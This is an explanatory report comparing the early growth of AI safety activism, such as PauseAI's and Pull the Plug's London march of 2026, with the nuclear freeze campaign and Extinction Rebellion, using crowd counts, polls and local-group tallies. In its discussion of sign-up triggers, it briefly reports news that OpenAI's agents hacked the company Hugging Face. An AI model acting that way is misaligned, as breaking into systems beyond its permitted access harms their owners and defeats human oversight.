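# How Fast AI Safety Activism Has Grown Compared with the Nuclear Freeze, Extinction Rebellion and Fridays for Future

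## How the early growth of a protest movement is measured

AI safety activism is public campaigning for governments and companies to slow, pause or regulate the development of frontier AI, the most advanced artificial intelligence systems at any given time. Many supporters fear that such systems could escape human control, and some fear human extinction. The activism became organised in 2023, when PauseAI was founded as an international group calling for a pause in frontier AI development. Nearly three years later, in February 2026, the biggest AI protest in Britain up to then drew an estimated 300 people at its peak, according to *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report in the online AI publication Transformer. Does a march of that size show slow or normal growth for a protest movement of that age?

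This report compares AI safety activism with three earlier movements. The nuclear freeze campaign, in the United States in the early 1980s, called on the US and Soviet governments to jointly stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Extinction Rebellion began in Britain in 2018 and uses mass non-violent law-breaking to press governments on climate change. In April 2019 its supporters blocked five road junctions in central London for ten days, a protest that Kenward and Brick (2024) studied in detail in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*. Fridays for Future is the wave of school strikes for the climate that grew out of Greta Thunberg's solitary protest outside the Swedish parliament in 2018 (Waging Nonviolence, *Where is the AI safety movement?*). All three became famous, which most protest movements never do, so they are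 a demanding standard for comparison.

### Four measures

One can compare movements as different as these by the size of their largest event, their number of members or sign-ups, their number of local groups, and their standing in opinion polls.

A movement's peak event is the largest single day, or linked series of days, of protest that it has held by a given date. Its size is the number of participants, regardless of the effort or risk each took on. Someone who walked through London for an afternoon counts the same as someone who sat in a blocked junction until the police arrested them. There is no reliable total for Extinction Rebellion's ten days in April 2019. Kenward and Brick treat the number as unknown, but find the organisers' claim of tens of thousands credible because police made more than 1,000 arrests and the junctions stayed mostly shut.

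Measuring a linked series of protests also requires adding up hundreds of local counts. For *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024), the economists Gethin and Pons identified 14 American movements from the records of the Crowd Counting Consortium, a research project that has logged nearly all US protests since January 2017. Over half of the logged protests had no attendance figure and counted as zero in the totals, so a total such as the 4 million for the first Women's March, in January 2017, is a minimum.

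A member is a person whom an organisation counts as belonging to it under its own rules. A sign-up is a person who has left contact details or a signature and may never do anything else. Pull the Plug, a British group that disrupts AI industry events, had about 300 members in the autumn of 2026, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a republished news report. At about the same time, PauseAI took in 681 volunteer sign-ups in one week. The two figures are not directly comparable, because nobody yet knew how many of the 681 would turn up to anything.

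Sign-ups also follow the news closely. PauseAI's weekly rate doubled to about 100 after reports that OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, then reached 681 in the week when a researcher at Anthropic resigned with a warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. The reports and the resignation were both trigger events, meaning outside events or news stories after which participation jumps. Some movements have no membership figure. Gethin and Pons observe that many recent protests bring people together through social media, without the parties or unions that would once have kept membership lists.

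A local group is a named branch or chapter that meets in one place. The number of local groups measures a movement's geographical reach and little else, because a group of four counts as much as a group of four hundred, and an inactive group can stay listed on a website for years. A stricter measure counts the places where an event took place. Gethin and Pons counted the US counties with at least one protest and found 220 for the protests against the 2017 "Muslim ban" and 1,381 for those that followed the killing of George Floyd in 2020.

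Polls include people who will never march, and they can show broad support for a goal while the movement behind it is still small. When the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, surveyed the public in 2025, 72 percent of respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in 2023. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites this result while describing protests that were still very small. Respondents can agree with a goal without doing anything to support it, and a majority may have agreed with it before the campaign began.

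### Counting a crowd

The size of a large demonstration is estimated by multiplying the area of the crowd by its density. Herbert Jacobs, a journalism professor at Berkeley, developed this method in the 1960s while students protested against the Vietnam War below his office window. His rule of thumb, which is still used, is about one person per square metre in a loose crowd, two in a dense crowd and four in a very dense one.

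In *How many were there when it mattered?* (2011), Watson and Yip used the method to check two attendance figures for a vigil in Hong Kong's Victoria Park. The organisers claimed 150,000 people and the police 77,000. The park's area was 42,000 square metres, so the organisers' figure required about 3.6 people per square metre and the police figure about 1.8. Watson and Yip put the real density at slightly under 2.

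Errors in area and density combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the area is uncertain by 6 percent and the density by 8 percent, the crowd estimate is uncertain by 10 percent. Watson and Yip expect roughly this precision from a moderately good photograph. At that precision, two honest estimates should seldom differ by a factor of two.

The same arithmetic also sets an upper limit on crowd size. The far-right activist Tommy Robinson claimed that three million people had joined his "Unite the Kingdom" march in London in September 2025. In Full Fact's *How accurate are crowd counts at large events?*, the crowd researcher Milad Haghani used a deliberately generous area of 28,000 square metres for the march. Even 300,000 people in that space would mean 10.7 per square metre, which is physically impossible. Haghani estimated that 60,000 to 90,000 people took part.

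Marches are harder to count than vigils. The New Statesman (2019) pointed out that a photograph taken at one moment undercounts a long march, because the front may reach the destination while the back is still gathering, and people join and leave along the way. Watson and Yip recommend placing counters at two points on the route and asking a sample of people at the later point whether they joined after the earlier one. The total is the count at the earlier point plus the estimated number of people at the later point who joined in between. For a Hong Kong march in 2006, this method gave a standard error of 2 percent.

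The method counts everyone who took part at any time, so its total can be higher than a count at the busiest moment. For the London march of February 2026, Transformer reported 300 people at the peak and Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day. PauseAI (2026) announced "more than 300", and a participant writing for Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) recalled "thousands". Press figures are not always independent of organisers' figures. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* also gives "more than 300", and its description of the route matches PauseAI's press release almost word for word.

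Crowd size can also be estimated from phone records. *Estimating Attendance From Cellular Network Data* (2015) used logs of when a phone was in use and which mast handled it, and tested its estimates on football matches with known attendance. The estimates can't be tested this way for a street march, and the method assumes that everyone carries a phone that is switched on. *Image as Data* (2018) used software to count the faces in protest photographs for each place and day, and its totals correlated at 0.76 (on a logarithmic scale) with other estimates for the 2017 Women's March. That is good enough to rank protests by size but much less useful for estimating the size of any one. Neither method helps with the crowds of the early 1980s.

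In practice, the published figures usually come from the organisers or the police, and Watson and Yip and Full Fact give several pairs:

| Demonstration | Organisers | Police | Organisers' figure ÷ police figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million Man March, Washington, 1995 | 1.5 to 2 million | 400,000 | 3.8 to 5 |
| Stop the War, London, 2003 | 1 to 2 million | 750,000 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| Stop the War, London, 2007 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 6 |
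| Victoria Park vigil, Hong Kong, 2011 | 150,000 | 77,000 | 1.9 |
| Pro-Palestine march, London, 2023 | 800,000 | 300,000 | 2.7 |

Organisers have a reason to give high estimates, because a movement that looks large can recruit more easily. Police mostly want to manage the crowd, though protesters often accuse them of undercounting. In the Hong Kong cases, Watson and Yip's estimates were close to the police figures, and the photograph counts in *Image as Data* also supported the police figures for South Korea.

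Police figures are not always available, however. After the Million Man March, the US National Park Service faced threats of legal action over its low estimate, and the Park Police stopped issuing official estimates. London's police were not publishing counts in early 2019 either, according to the New Statesman. Extinction Rebellion's blockade and the global school strikes took place that year. The Metropolitan Police has since resumed publishing counts, and told Full Fact that it combines drone, helicopter and CCTV footage with density estimates.

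Given gaps like those in the table, a twofold difference between two movements' peak events may be due only to who did the counting, but a hundredfold difference is too large to explain that way.

### Concern, salience and support

Pollsters ask about a cause in several ways, and the answers do not rise and fall together. Concern is how worried people are. Kenward and Brick, for instance, asked whether respondents worried about the effects of climate change in their lifetime. Salience is how important people think an issue is, regardless of which side they take. Gallup measures it by asking Americans to name the country's most important problems. Support can mean support for a movement's demand or for the movement itself and its methods, and many people support one without the other.

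Measures of public opinion changed by different amounts around Extinction Rebellion's April 2019 protest. In Kenward and Brick's survey, concern rose by only about 0.16 of a standard deviation from before the protest to after it. In separate polling that asked people to pick the three most important issues facing the country, the share who chose the environment rose from roughly 17 to roughly 27 percent. Support for the movement's demand for a Citizens' Assembly (a randomly selected panel that would decide climate policy) did not rise significantly. Average support for disruptive protest did not rise significantly either, although opinions about it became more spread out.

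Salience is probably the easiest of these to shift, but it fades. Gethin and Pons found that the importance Americans gave to an issue rose by about 0.15 of a standard deviation in the first month of a protest movement and returned to normal after three or four months. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from an experiment in which 2,573 British adults each read one news article about a disruptive protest and 649 read none. Readers were more likely than non-readers to name the environment as a top national problem and slightly more supportive of environmental policies. They were also slightly less likely to call themselves environmentalists, and their concern about climate change was not measurably different.

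The Ada Lovelace Institute's 72 percent figure is about regulation, which is a demand. It doesn't measure how many of those people would rank AI near the top of their worries.

### Separating a polling effect from a trend

A polling effect is a change in surveyed opinion that a movement caused, not one that merely coincided with it. The distinction matters because opinion is often already changing, and because growing public worry can itself lead to more protests.

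In an invented example, 40 percent of people in towns that held a march were worried about an issue in the month before it, and 46 percent in the month after. In towns without a march, the share rose from 38 to 42 percent. Subtracting this 4-point rise from the 6-point rise in the towns with a march gives an estimated effect of 2 points. But if television pictures of the march also raised worry by 1 point everywhere, its true effect in the towns that held one was 3 points, and the estimate is a third too low.

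Gethin and Pons used a difference-in-differences method, comparing changes in US counties with and without protests. They also compared the whole country before and after protests. Unlike the county comparison, this captures the effects of television coverage, but it also captures everything else that happened that month, including the event that triggered the protests. They therefore looked separately at movements that organisers had planned months ahead, such as the Women's Marches, where sudden outrage could not explain a shift. The rise in salience was smaller for these movements, at about 0.05 of a standard deviation, and vanished after a month, perhaps partly because the movements themselves were smaller. They found almost no effect on policy views, except from the George Floyd protests, and kept that conclusion in the revised version of the paper, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*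 (2024).

Surveying the same people repeatedly removes a different problem, which is that two polls may differ only because different people answered. Kenward and Brick's polling company questioned 832 people before the April 2019 protest, 540 of them during it and 442 afterwards. Such a panel still cannot tell the protest apart from other news of the same weeks, and in this case there was a widely watched David Attenborough documentary as well as the school strikes. So they checked whether people who had learned of Extinction Rebellion between surveys changed more than people who had not. For concern, they did not. (Extinction Rebellion commissioned the data, and Kenward had taken part in the protest, though he and Brick registered their main analysis plan before analysing the results.)

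A tighter test compares people interviewed just before a protest with people interviewed just after it. Germany's Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey, conducts interviews all year round, so which group a person falls into is close to random. Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, made this comparison for 17 climate protests between 2016 and 2020, using 24,535 observations. The share of people concerned about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher in the fortnight after a protest, a period too short for the long-term rise in concern to explain much of the difference. *Do protests influence environmental attitudes?* (2022) reports a similar comparison for Extinction Rebellion's April 2019 campaign.

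Ordinary polls are too small to reliably detect an effect of 1.2 points. With 1,000 respondents and opinion evenly split, the margin of error is about 3 points either way on a single poll and more than 4 on the difference between two such polls. When campaigners cite a 2-point rise after a march, the change may be sampling error.

Survey experiments give the clearest evidence of causation, but they are less realistic. Kenward and Brick randomly assigned 1,441 people to watch a BBC report on the protest, watch an activist's video, read a *Daily Mail* article, or watch a clip about Shakespeare's London house. Support for disruption rose markedly among those who saw the activist's video, rose a little among those who saw the BBC report, and did not change among those who read the *Mail* article. Concern about the environment did not change in any group. Because the assignment was random, the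 material must have caused the differences. The experiment cannot show how long they lasted, or how many people would ordinarily have come across the activist's video.

### When the clock starts

Growth is measured as size over time, so an error in the start date distorts it as much as an error in the crowd count. Transformer dates PauseAI to 2023 but gives no month, so based on that source alone the group was between 26 and 37 months old at the February 2026 march. Pull the Plug began at the end of 2025 according to Transformer and in January 2026 according to Formosa Deportiva. This small difference matters because the group helped organise a march within about two months of either date.

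Gethin and Pons date the start of each movement to a sudden rise in protests on its topic. This suits their study, which looks at how opinion changed after the rise. Using the same starting point to measure growth would leave out the quiet months beforehand, so every movement would seem to have started large. Fridays for Future, for example, would start with crowds of pupils, and the weeks when it was one girl with a placard would be left out.

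In all the comparisons that follow, a movement's start date is its first public call or action under its own name, and its age in months is counted from then. Earlier preparation does not count, so the age of AI safety activism excludes the years before 2023 when people worried about AI worked inside laboratories, governments and think tanks. A new organisation does not change the start date. Pull the Plug was a few weeks old when it marched through London, but the movement it belonged to dated from 2023.

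## The US nuclear freeze campaign, 1980 to 1984

The freeze campaign began as an attempt to unite American peace groups behind one demand. In 1979 several of them, including the Quaker-run American Friends Service Committee, wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, thought the public would accept a halt only if it bound both sides. She argued this in December 1979 at the annual meeting of Mobilization for Survival, a large anti-nuclear organisation, promising that "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you" (Wittner, *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*).

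She then drafted the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", a four-page proposal that her own small institute and three peace groups published in April 1980. In it she argued that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so a joint halt would leave neither side behind and would open the way to reductions. She and another activist, George Sommaripa, also wrote a plan for 1980 to 1984, in which the campaign would win over the peace groups, then the big interest groups, then the wider public, and only then enter electoral politics.

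The idea of a freeze predated the Call. The Republican senator Mark Hatfield had proposed a freeze on deployment in 1979, while the Senate was debating the SALT II arms treaty, and Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, traces the idea to President Lyndon Johnson in the 1960s. According to TIME's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, the Call attracted little attention until the following November. Its publication is still the campaign's start date, so the months below are counted from April 1980.

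### From three districts to a third of the electorate

The campaign's first success was a vote that the national organisers had not planned and did not want so early. Randall Kehler, who had spent 22 months in prison for refusing to cooperate with the Vietnam draft, began organising in western Massachusetts in January 1980 to put a freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts. His volunteers collected more than 12,000 signatures outside supermarkets and ran house meetings, film showings and school talks through the summer. In November 1980, when the campaign was seven months old, 59 percent of voters there backed the freeze.

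Ronald Reagan, who wanted a much larger arsenal, won the presidency on the same day. Wittner reports that the freeze passed in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it, and Maar reports that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities that Reagan carried. If both counts cover the same places, all three towns that rejected the freeze voted for Reagan.

In March 1981, 11 months after it began, the campaign held its first national conference at Georgetown University in Washington. Some delegates saw the freeze as a goal in itself, while others, including Forsberg, saw it as a winnable first battle in a wider fight against militarism. They settled on the single demand and on slow local education, because broader criticism of American foreign policy would have put off people who had never joined a protest. Bradford Martin (2011), in *Calling to Halt*, quotes Forsberg's wish for a "very middle class" movement.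 The campaign made Kehler its national coordinator and put its headquarters in St. Louis, turning down offers of space from East Coast peace groups.

That same month, 16 towns in Vermont and New Hampshire passed freeze resolutions at their annual town meetings. A year later, in March 1982, 159 of Vermont's 180 towns did so. The votes had no legal force over foreign policy, but they brought national press attention to the campaign, which was then 23 months old. By the middle of 1982, Wittner writes, it was established in three-quarters of the country's congressional districts.

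The campaign held its largest event on 12 June 1982, 26 months after it began, when a crowd marched from the United Nations to Central Park in New York. Wittner and Maar put the crowd at nearly a million people and Martin at about 750,000, both well under 1 percent of the US population. The march was the largest political rally in American history up to then.

Mobilization for Survival, the older peace group SANE and other established organisations, rather than the freeze campaign, staged the rally to coincide with a UN special session on disarmament. Some marchers had come from Japan, Europe and Zambia, and the performers included Bruce Springsteen and Linda Ronstadt. The turnout therefore reflects the whole disarmament movement on a day with a high-profile UN event and free music, and the freeze campaign presumably had fewer committed supporters.

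Historians describe the size of the freeze campaign in signatures, votes and endorsements, and do not give a membership figure. In Britain, by contrast, Martin reports that the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew from 9,000 members in 1980 to more than 100,000 in 1985. The closest American equivalent is the more than 2.3 million names on the petition that the freeze campaign delivered to the US and Soviet missions to the UN, but signing it did not make someone a member.

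Many more people voted on the freeze than signed petitions for it, although voting took more effort. Wisconsin passed a freeze referendum in September 1982. In November, 31 months into the campaign, the question was on the ballot in nine more states, the District of Columbia and dozens of cities and counties. All of those states except Arizona passed it. Nationwide, about 18 million people voted on the freeze and 60 percent supported it. The places that voted held about a third of the American electorate, making this the largest single-issue referendum the country had held.

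California was the closest contest. Its measure, Proposition 12, only required the governor to write to the president, because state law did not allow a direct vote on national policy. Organisers needed a little over 300,000 signatures to get it onto the ballot and collected more than 700,000. They spent about $2 million on advertising, including an ad in which Paul Newman and Jack Lemmon played poker for matches beside a pool of gasoline. Opponents featured Charlton Heston in their own advertising. The measure won by 52 percent to 48, and the same voters elected a Republican senator who opposed the freeze.

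### What carried the growth

The campaign drew its first supporters from existing organizations. The peace groups that published the Call already had staff, mailing lists and local branches, and activists took freeze resolutions to the other groups they belonged to. Churches were the most important of these. Every major American denomination except the fundamentalist ones endorsed the freeze, and so did the National Council of Churches. In November 1982 the 276 Roman Catholic bishops, whose church had also endorsed it, debated a draft letter that condemned the arms race and the idea of a winnable nuclear war. The White House took this seriously because Reagan had won the Catholic vote by one percentage point in 1980.

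Organisations kept endorsing the freeze after the large rallies ended. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, declined to support Proposition 12 in 1982 but had endorsed the freeze by October 1983. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures had also endorsed it.

The demand fit in one sentence that anyone could understand, which mattered because arms control had been a subject for specialists who argued about throw-weights and warhead counts. Forsberg told TIME that she wanted a goal that was "simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people." Because the freeze would apply to both sides, supporters could also answer the charge that they wanted only America to disarm.

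The Californian businessman Harold Willens, who paid for much of the Proposition 12 campaign, had a promise of verification added to its text. He also had a line removed that would have moved weapons money to social spending, because polls suggested that it could lose the measure almost 10 percent of the vote. Martin argues that edits like these won over the mainstream but weakened the moral case against militarism. They also left a text that many politicians could endorse without changing how they voted on weapons.

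In his first year as president, Ronald Reagan announced the largest peacetime defence budget in American history and, in August 1981, production of the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill by radiation while sparing buildings. He said a limited exchange of nuclear weapons could take place without becoming an all-out war. His secretary of state, Alexander Haig, said NATO's plans included exploding a warhead as a demonstration. About a year into Reagan's term, 63 percent of Americans in a TIME poll saw a real chance of nuclear war somewhere in the world within five years.

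That fear was widespread before the two events often credited with spreading it. Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, first a series of *New Yorker* essays, described in detail what a nuclear war would do to life on the planet, and it was drawing wide attention by the spring of 1982. Ground Zero Week, organised by Roger Molander, who had worked on nuclear weapons for three presidents, brought teach-ins, films and candlelight vigils to 650 communities from 18 to 25 April 1982. Both may have helped draw the crowd to Central Park that June. But they seem to have enlarged a campaign that was already winning local votes, since Massachusetts voted before Reagan took office and Vermont voted before Ground Zero Week.

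### What the polls measured

Almost every poll on the freeze in 1982 and 1983 found a large majority in favour. Wittner cites an average of 72 percent support and 20 percent opposition across five polls taken in 1983, virtually unchanged from six polls in 1982. But the results depended heavily on what the question included. The best-known results for and against the freeze came from the same New York Times/CBS poll, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage*. In a Gallup poll reported in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement* (1982), majorities supported something more drastic than a freeze. An older Harris result comes from *Public Opinion Poll on SALT II*, a hostile column on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly.

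| Poll | Proposal | Percent in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Harris, before the campaign | US-Soviet agreement to end all nuclear weapons testing | 74 |
| Gallup, by March 1982 | Both countries cut their arsenals by half | More than 75 |
| Newsweek, March 1982 | A nuclear freeze | 60 |
| New York Times/CBS, 1982 | Both countries freeze their arsenals at present levels | 72 |
| New York Times/CBS, 1982 | A freeze that would allow the Soviets an advantage | 30 |

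In the New York Times/CBS poll, support for a freeze fell by 42 percentage points when the question mentioned a Soviet advantage. Schlafly argued in her column that the Harris result would also have been quite different if the question had raised the possibility that only the United States would really stop. White House briefing material in the Reagan Library targeted this weakness in public support, stressing how new the Soviet missiles were and claiming that an existing Soviet advantage would grow under a freeze.

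The drop does not show that the 72 percent were insincere. Forsberg had never suggested a freeze that would leave one side ahead, which is a different proposal from a freeze between equals. People disagreed about whether the two sides were equal and whether anyone could check. Reagan said they were not equal, and few voters could judge for themselves. Support of this kind is real but conditional, and a trusted president can convince voters that the conditions are not met.

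Many people also appear to have treated the question as hypothetical. Evangelical Christians favoured a freeze by more than three to one in a Gallup poll and still supported Reagan. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1983) interpreted the results to mean that they would welcome a freeze if the Soviets agreed to inspections, but did not expect this to happen. Yankelovich and Doble's *Public mood* (1984) found a similar mixture in the wider public. Most Americans opposed communism, but they no longer saw the Soviets in black and white and thought that the United States could neither win nor survive a nuclear exchange. Yankelovich and Doble concluded that the public was ready for more far-reaching arms control.

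The campaign probably did not create this majority. In the Harris poll, taken before the Call existed, 74 percent favoured a joint test ban. The freeze won 59 percent of the vote in western Massachusetts in 1980 and 60 percent across all the 1982 referenda, though these were very different electorates. In the *Newsweek* poll of March 1982, 60 percent favoured a freeze, while 43 percent had never heard of the freeze campaign. At least 3 percent of the sample must therefore have supported a freeze without having heard of the campaign, and the share would be about 26 percent if the two answers were unrelated.

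None of these surveys compared places with and without a campaign, so they can't rule out that the campaign affected opinion, which might otherwise have moved towards Reagan's position. Support held steady between 1982 and 1983 while Reagan repeatedly attacked the freeze in speeches. In *Freezing out the public*, Entman and Rojecki (1993) describe majority opinion as stable and perhaps deeply felt, and argue that news coverage of the movement helped to keep that majority quiet.

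Reagan was more successful at discrediting the freeze movement than at turning people against a freeze. In October 1982 he claimed that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest supporters of the freeze. At a press conference in November he said there was "plenty of evidence" of foreign involvement, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*. His sources were two *Reader's Digest* articles and a House committee report, but the committee's chairman said that the FBI and CIA had no evidence that the Soviets directed the movement. Even so, 39 percent of Americans in a TIME poll after the referenda agreed that foreign Communists had duped the movement's leaders.

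The campaign's most plausible effect was to make the freeze, which most people already favored, a more prominent issue. It got the freeze onto ballots and into sermons and the evening news. In April 1982 the White House aide Red Cavaney warned in a memo that the freeze was likely to dominate public debate, crowding out almost every issue except jobs.

### Congress and the decline

Politicians had seen the same polls, and the Democrat Edward Markey introduced a freeze resolution in the House in February 1982. Hatfield and Edward Kennedy introduced one in the Senate in March. In August the House rejected a version by two votes, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982). The November elections added 26 votes for the freeze, and in May 1983, 37 months after the Call, the House passed a resolution by a wide margin.

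By then the resolution was much weaker than Forsberg's proposal. It was not binding, covered only weapons whose numbers both sides could agree on how to verify, and left the two governments to decide when and how to begin. Congress could revoke it if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. Within weeks both chambers voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile with ten warheads. The Republican-led Senate rejected the freeze that autumn.

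Congress had briefly gone further in December 1982, when it refused Reagan the money to start producing the MX missile immediately. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, called this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history and credited the freeze movement with stimulating it. The vote came a month after the referenda, which supports their view. But members also had another reason to hesitate, because there was no agreed plan for where to base the missile, and they only delayed the money. That delay of about five months was the campaign's only result in Congress that affected a weapon.

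In March 1983, with the freeze resolution before the House, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to destroy incoming missiles in flight, which critics named "Star Wars". It let him answer the freeze campaign by speaking of a world safe from nuclear weapons while the US kept producing them. His ally, the physicist Edward Teller, had written to him in July 1982 that such technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to supporters of a freeze.

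In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course. Maar thinks that this, on top of Star Wars, weakened public support for the freeze. The 1983 polling average does not clearly contradict him, since some of those polls may have been taken before the airliner was shot down. On 20 November 1983 nearly 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and the White House prepared an elaborate response to it. The film showed what the campaign had been warning of to far more people than Schell or Ground Zero Week had reached, but Maar records no revival of the movement after it.

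The 1984 election was the last step in Forsberg's four-year plan. The Democrats put the freeze in their platform, and an organisation called Freeze Voter '84 worked to defeat Reagan. But the Democratic nominee, Walter Mondale, was lukewarm about the freeze and did not make arms control a defining issue, and Reagan won easily. Polls showed majority support for the freeze, but other issues decided the election. Press coverage had already fallen sharply after 1983. In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE to form the organisation now known as Peace Action.

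Maar blames the decline partly on the campaign's success. It grew so fast and so broad that politicians could borrow its name without consequence, and it moved from town meetings to Washington, where it was weakest. Local activists in California complained that Willens's advertisements won the vote without building a network that could produce a hundred letters to a congressman at short notice. Martin also blames the lack of a militant wing. The campaign went from its first ballot win to its Senate defeat in about three years.

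### Whether it changed Reagan's policy

Historians disagree about whether the campaign achieved anything beyond the referenda. Maar sorts the main books into two camps. David Meyer's *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), David Cortright's *Peace Works* (1993) and Wittner's history of the disarmament movement credit the campaign with real influence, and Maar agrees. J. Michael Hogan's *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign* (1994) and a 2003 book by Christian Peterson argue against this. Several biographical studies of Reagan give the movement little role, portraying him as someone who had long hated nuclear weapons and worked to abolish them on his own initiative.

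The evidence that the freeze worried the White House is very strong because much of it comes from Reagan's own officials. David Gergen, his communications director, recalled that many colleagues saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program." His recollection appears in Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), a study of how protest affected US arms control policy. Robert McFarlane, later national security adviser, ran a group with members from the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department to fight the freeze. Officials placed opinion articles and telephoned governors, and Elizabeth Dole, Reagan's head of public liaison, set up a "Wisconsin Anti Freeze Effort".

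There is also good evidence that the administration changed how it talked. It had come into office talking openly of limited and winnable nuclear wars. In 1982 one aide argued that the White House could not co-opt the movement without adopting its language. On 17 April 1982, five weeks after the freeze resolution reached the Senate, Reagan said on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and he repeated it for years. Private conviction alone does not explain why the change came that month.

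The freeze's effect on what the United States negotiated is harder to trace. Wittner's best evidence comes from the memoirs of George Shultz, Haig's successor. Shultz recalled that in the autumn of 1983 Reagan said that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. This ties the idea directly to political pressure. But western Europeans were also protesting that autumn, against American missiles due to arrive in their own countries, and they had influenced Washington before. In 1982, Steven Miller argued in The New Leader's *Nuclear Arms Control* that feeling in Europe had already forced an early start to one set of talks with the Soviets, in November 1981. That was before the freeze had become a national issue in the United States. Miller expected the freeze to have a similar effect on talks about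 long-range weapons.

Wittner goes further and says that the campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s, because both countries had by then stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. The delay makes it hard to credit the campaign with this. Martin points out that production and deployment did not stop in the 1980s and that several new weapons systems entered service after Reagan's re-election. By the early 1990s, Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power and the Cold War had ended. Gorbachev did credit Western scientists, physicians and anti-war groups with shaping his thinking, so the campaign may have contributed indirectly by influencing him, but it was only one of the groups he was hearing from.

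The freeze campaign came closest to a treaty victory with the INF agreement of 1987, which removed American and Soviet medium-range missiles from Europe. Kemper argues in *More Than a FREEZE* that neither the peace movement nor diplomacy deserves sole credit, and that opposition politics, arms control talks and the campaign together made such a deal conceivable. This claim is more modest than Wittner's and fits the dates better. To sign the treaty, Reagan needed a Soviet partner willing to make large concessions, and he did not have one until March 1985, four months after the election that the freeze campaign had failed to win.

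## Extinction Rebellion in Britain, 2018 to 2023

Extinction Rebellion asked ordinary people to break the law together, whereas the nuclear freeze campaign grew through petitions, ballots and endorsements, and its leaders wanted it to look respectable. A small group of activists from climate and human rights campaigns and the Occupy movement planned Extinction Rebellion during 2018 as a project of the Rising Up! network. They demanded that the government tell the truth about climate change, that Britain halt biodiversity loss and reach net zero carbon emissions by 2025, and that citizens' assemblies decide how to get there. They hoped to cause enough disruption to force ministers to give in, and they relied on the claim that this takes the active involvement of only 3.5 percent of the population.

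### How the group grew

Extinction Rebellion started on 31 October 2018 with its first public action, a "Declaration of Rebellion" in Parliament Square. The organisers expected a few hundred people. More than 1,000 came, according to Rapid Transition Alliance's *Extinction Rebellion one year on and growing and learning quickly*, or more than 1,500, according to Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation. Greta Thunberg, then 15, spoke at the event, and the police arrested 15 people.

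Over the next few weeks, thousands of protesters blocked bridges and roads in central London. The police arrested about 85 more people there (Gardner, Carvalho and Valenstain, *Spreading rebellion?*, 2022). Resilience's *Extinction Rebellion* (2018) reports more than 100 arrests during a single week of action across the country.

Extinction Rebellion was five and a half months old when its April 2019 occupation began. The organisers put the number of participants in the tens of thousands. *A New Climate Movement?* (Saunders, Doherty and Hayes, 2020) gives the police total as 1,148 arrests of 1,076 people, more than ten times the number of arrests in the group's first weeks.

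A second London "rebellion" began on 7 October 2019, 11 months into the campaign, and lasted two weeks. Protesters blocked sites around Westminster, from Lambeth Bridge to Trafalgar Square, and the police again arrested many of them. The police eventually banned the protests. The High Court ruled the ban unlawful the following month, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Many Londoners support Extinction Rebellion's cause but not their tactics*.

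Extinction Rebellion counts anyone who accepts its principles and acts on them as part of the movement, so there is no formal membership figure to follow from year to year. An internal vote in October 2019, in which 3,754 activists took part on the messaging app Telegram, gives a rough idea of its active following. However, voting in a chat app takes much less commitment than sitting in a road, and many people who sat in the roads may never have joined the chat.

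The number of local groups is easier to track. Gardner and colleagues counted 1,265 groups worldwide on Extinction Rebellion's website in June 2021, 420 of them in the UK. They dated each group by the day it opened its Facebook page, since there was no better record of when it began. The table covers the 397 British groups they assigned to a period.

| Period | New UK groups | Average per month |
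|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2019 | 118 | – |
| February to June 2019 | 158 | 32 |
| July to September 2019 | 60 | 20 |
| October 2019 to April 2020 | 52 | 7 |
| May 2020 to June 2021 | 9 | Less than 1 |

Worldwide, the number of new groups jumped from 10 in October 2018 to 131 in November, just after the declaration, and peaked again in May 2019, just after the April occupation. Gardner and colleagues argue that these two protests caused the growth. The timing fits, and news coverage of a dramatic protest is an obvious way to recruit people. But the researchers found no comparable jump after six later protests, including the October rebellion, so big protests did not reliably produce new groups.

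The list of groups is Extinction Rebellion's own. The table shows how quickly people started groups, not how large or active the groups were.

Kenward and Brick write that the movement's growth tailed off after an unpopular protest at Canning Town station in east London on 17 October 2019. But the number of new British groups had already fallen from 32 a month in the spring to 20 a month in the summer. Gardner and colleagues suggest that Britain was running out of places without a group. The number fell more steeply in the seven months after October, which is consistent with damage from Canning Town, but that period includes the start of the pandemic. By the summer of 2020 lockdowns had made mass protest impossible for long periods, and hardly anyone was founding new groups.

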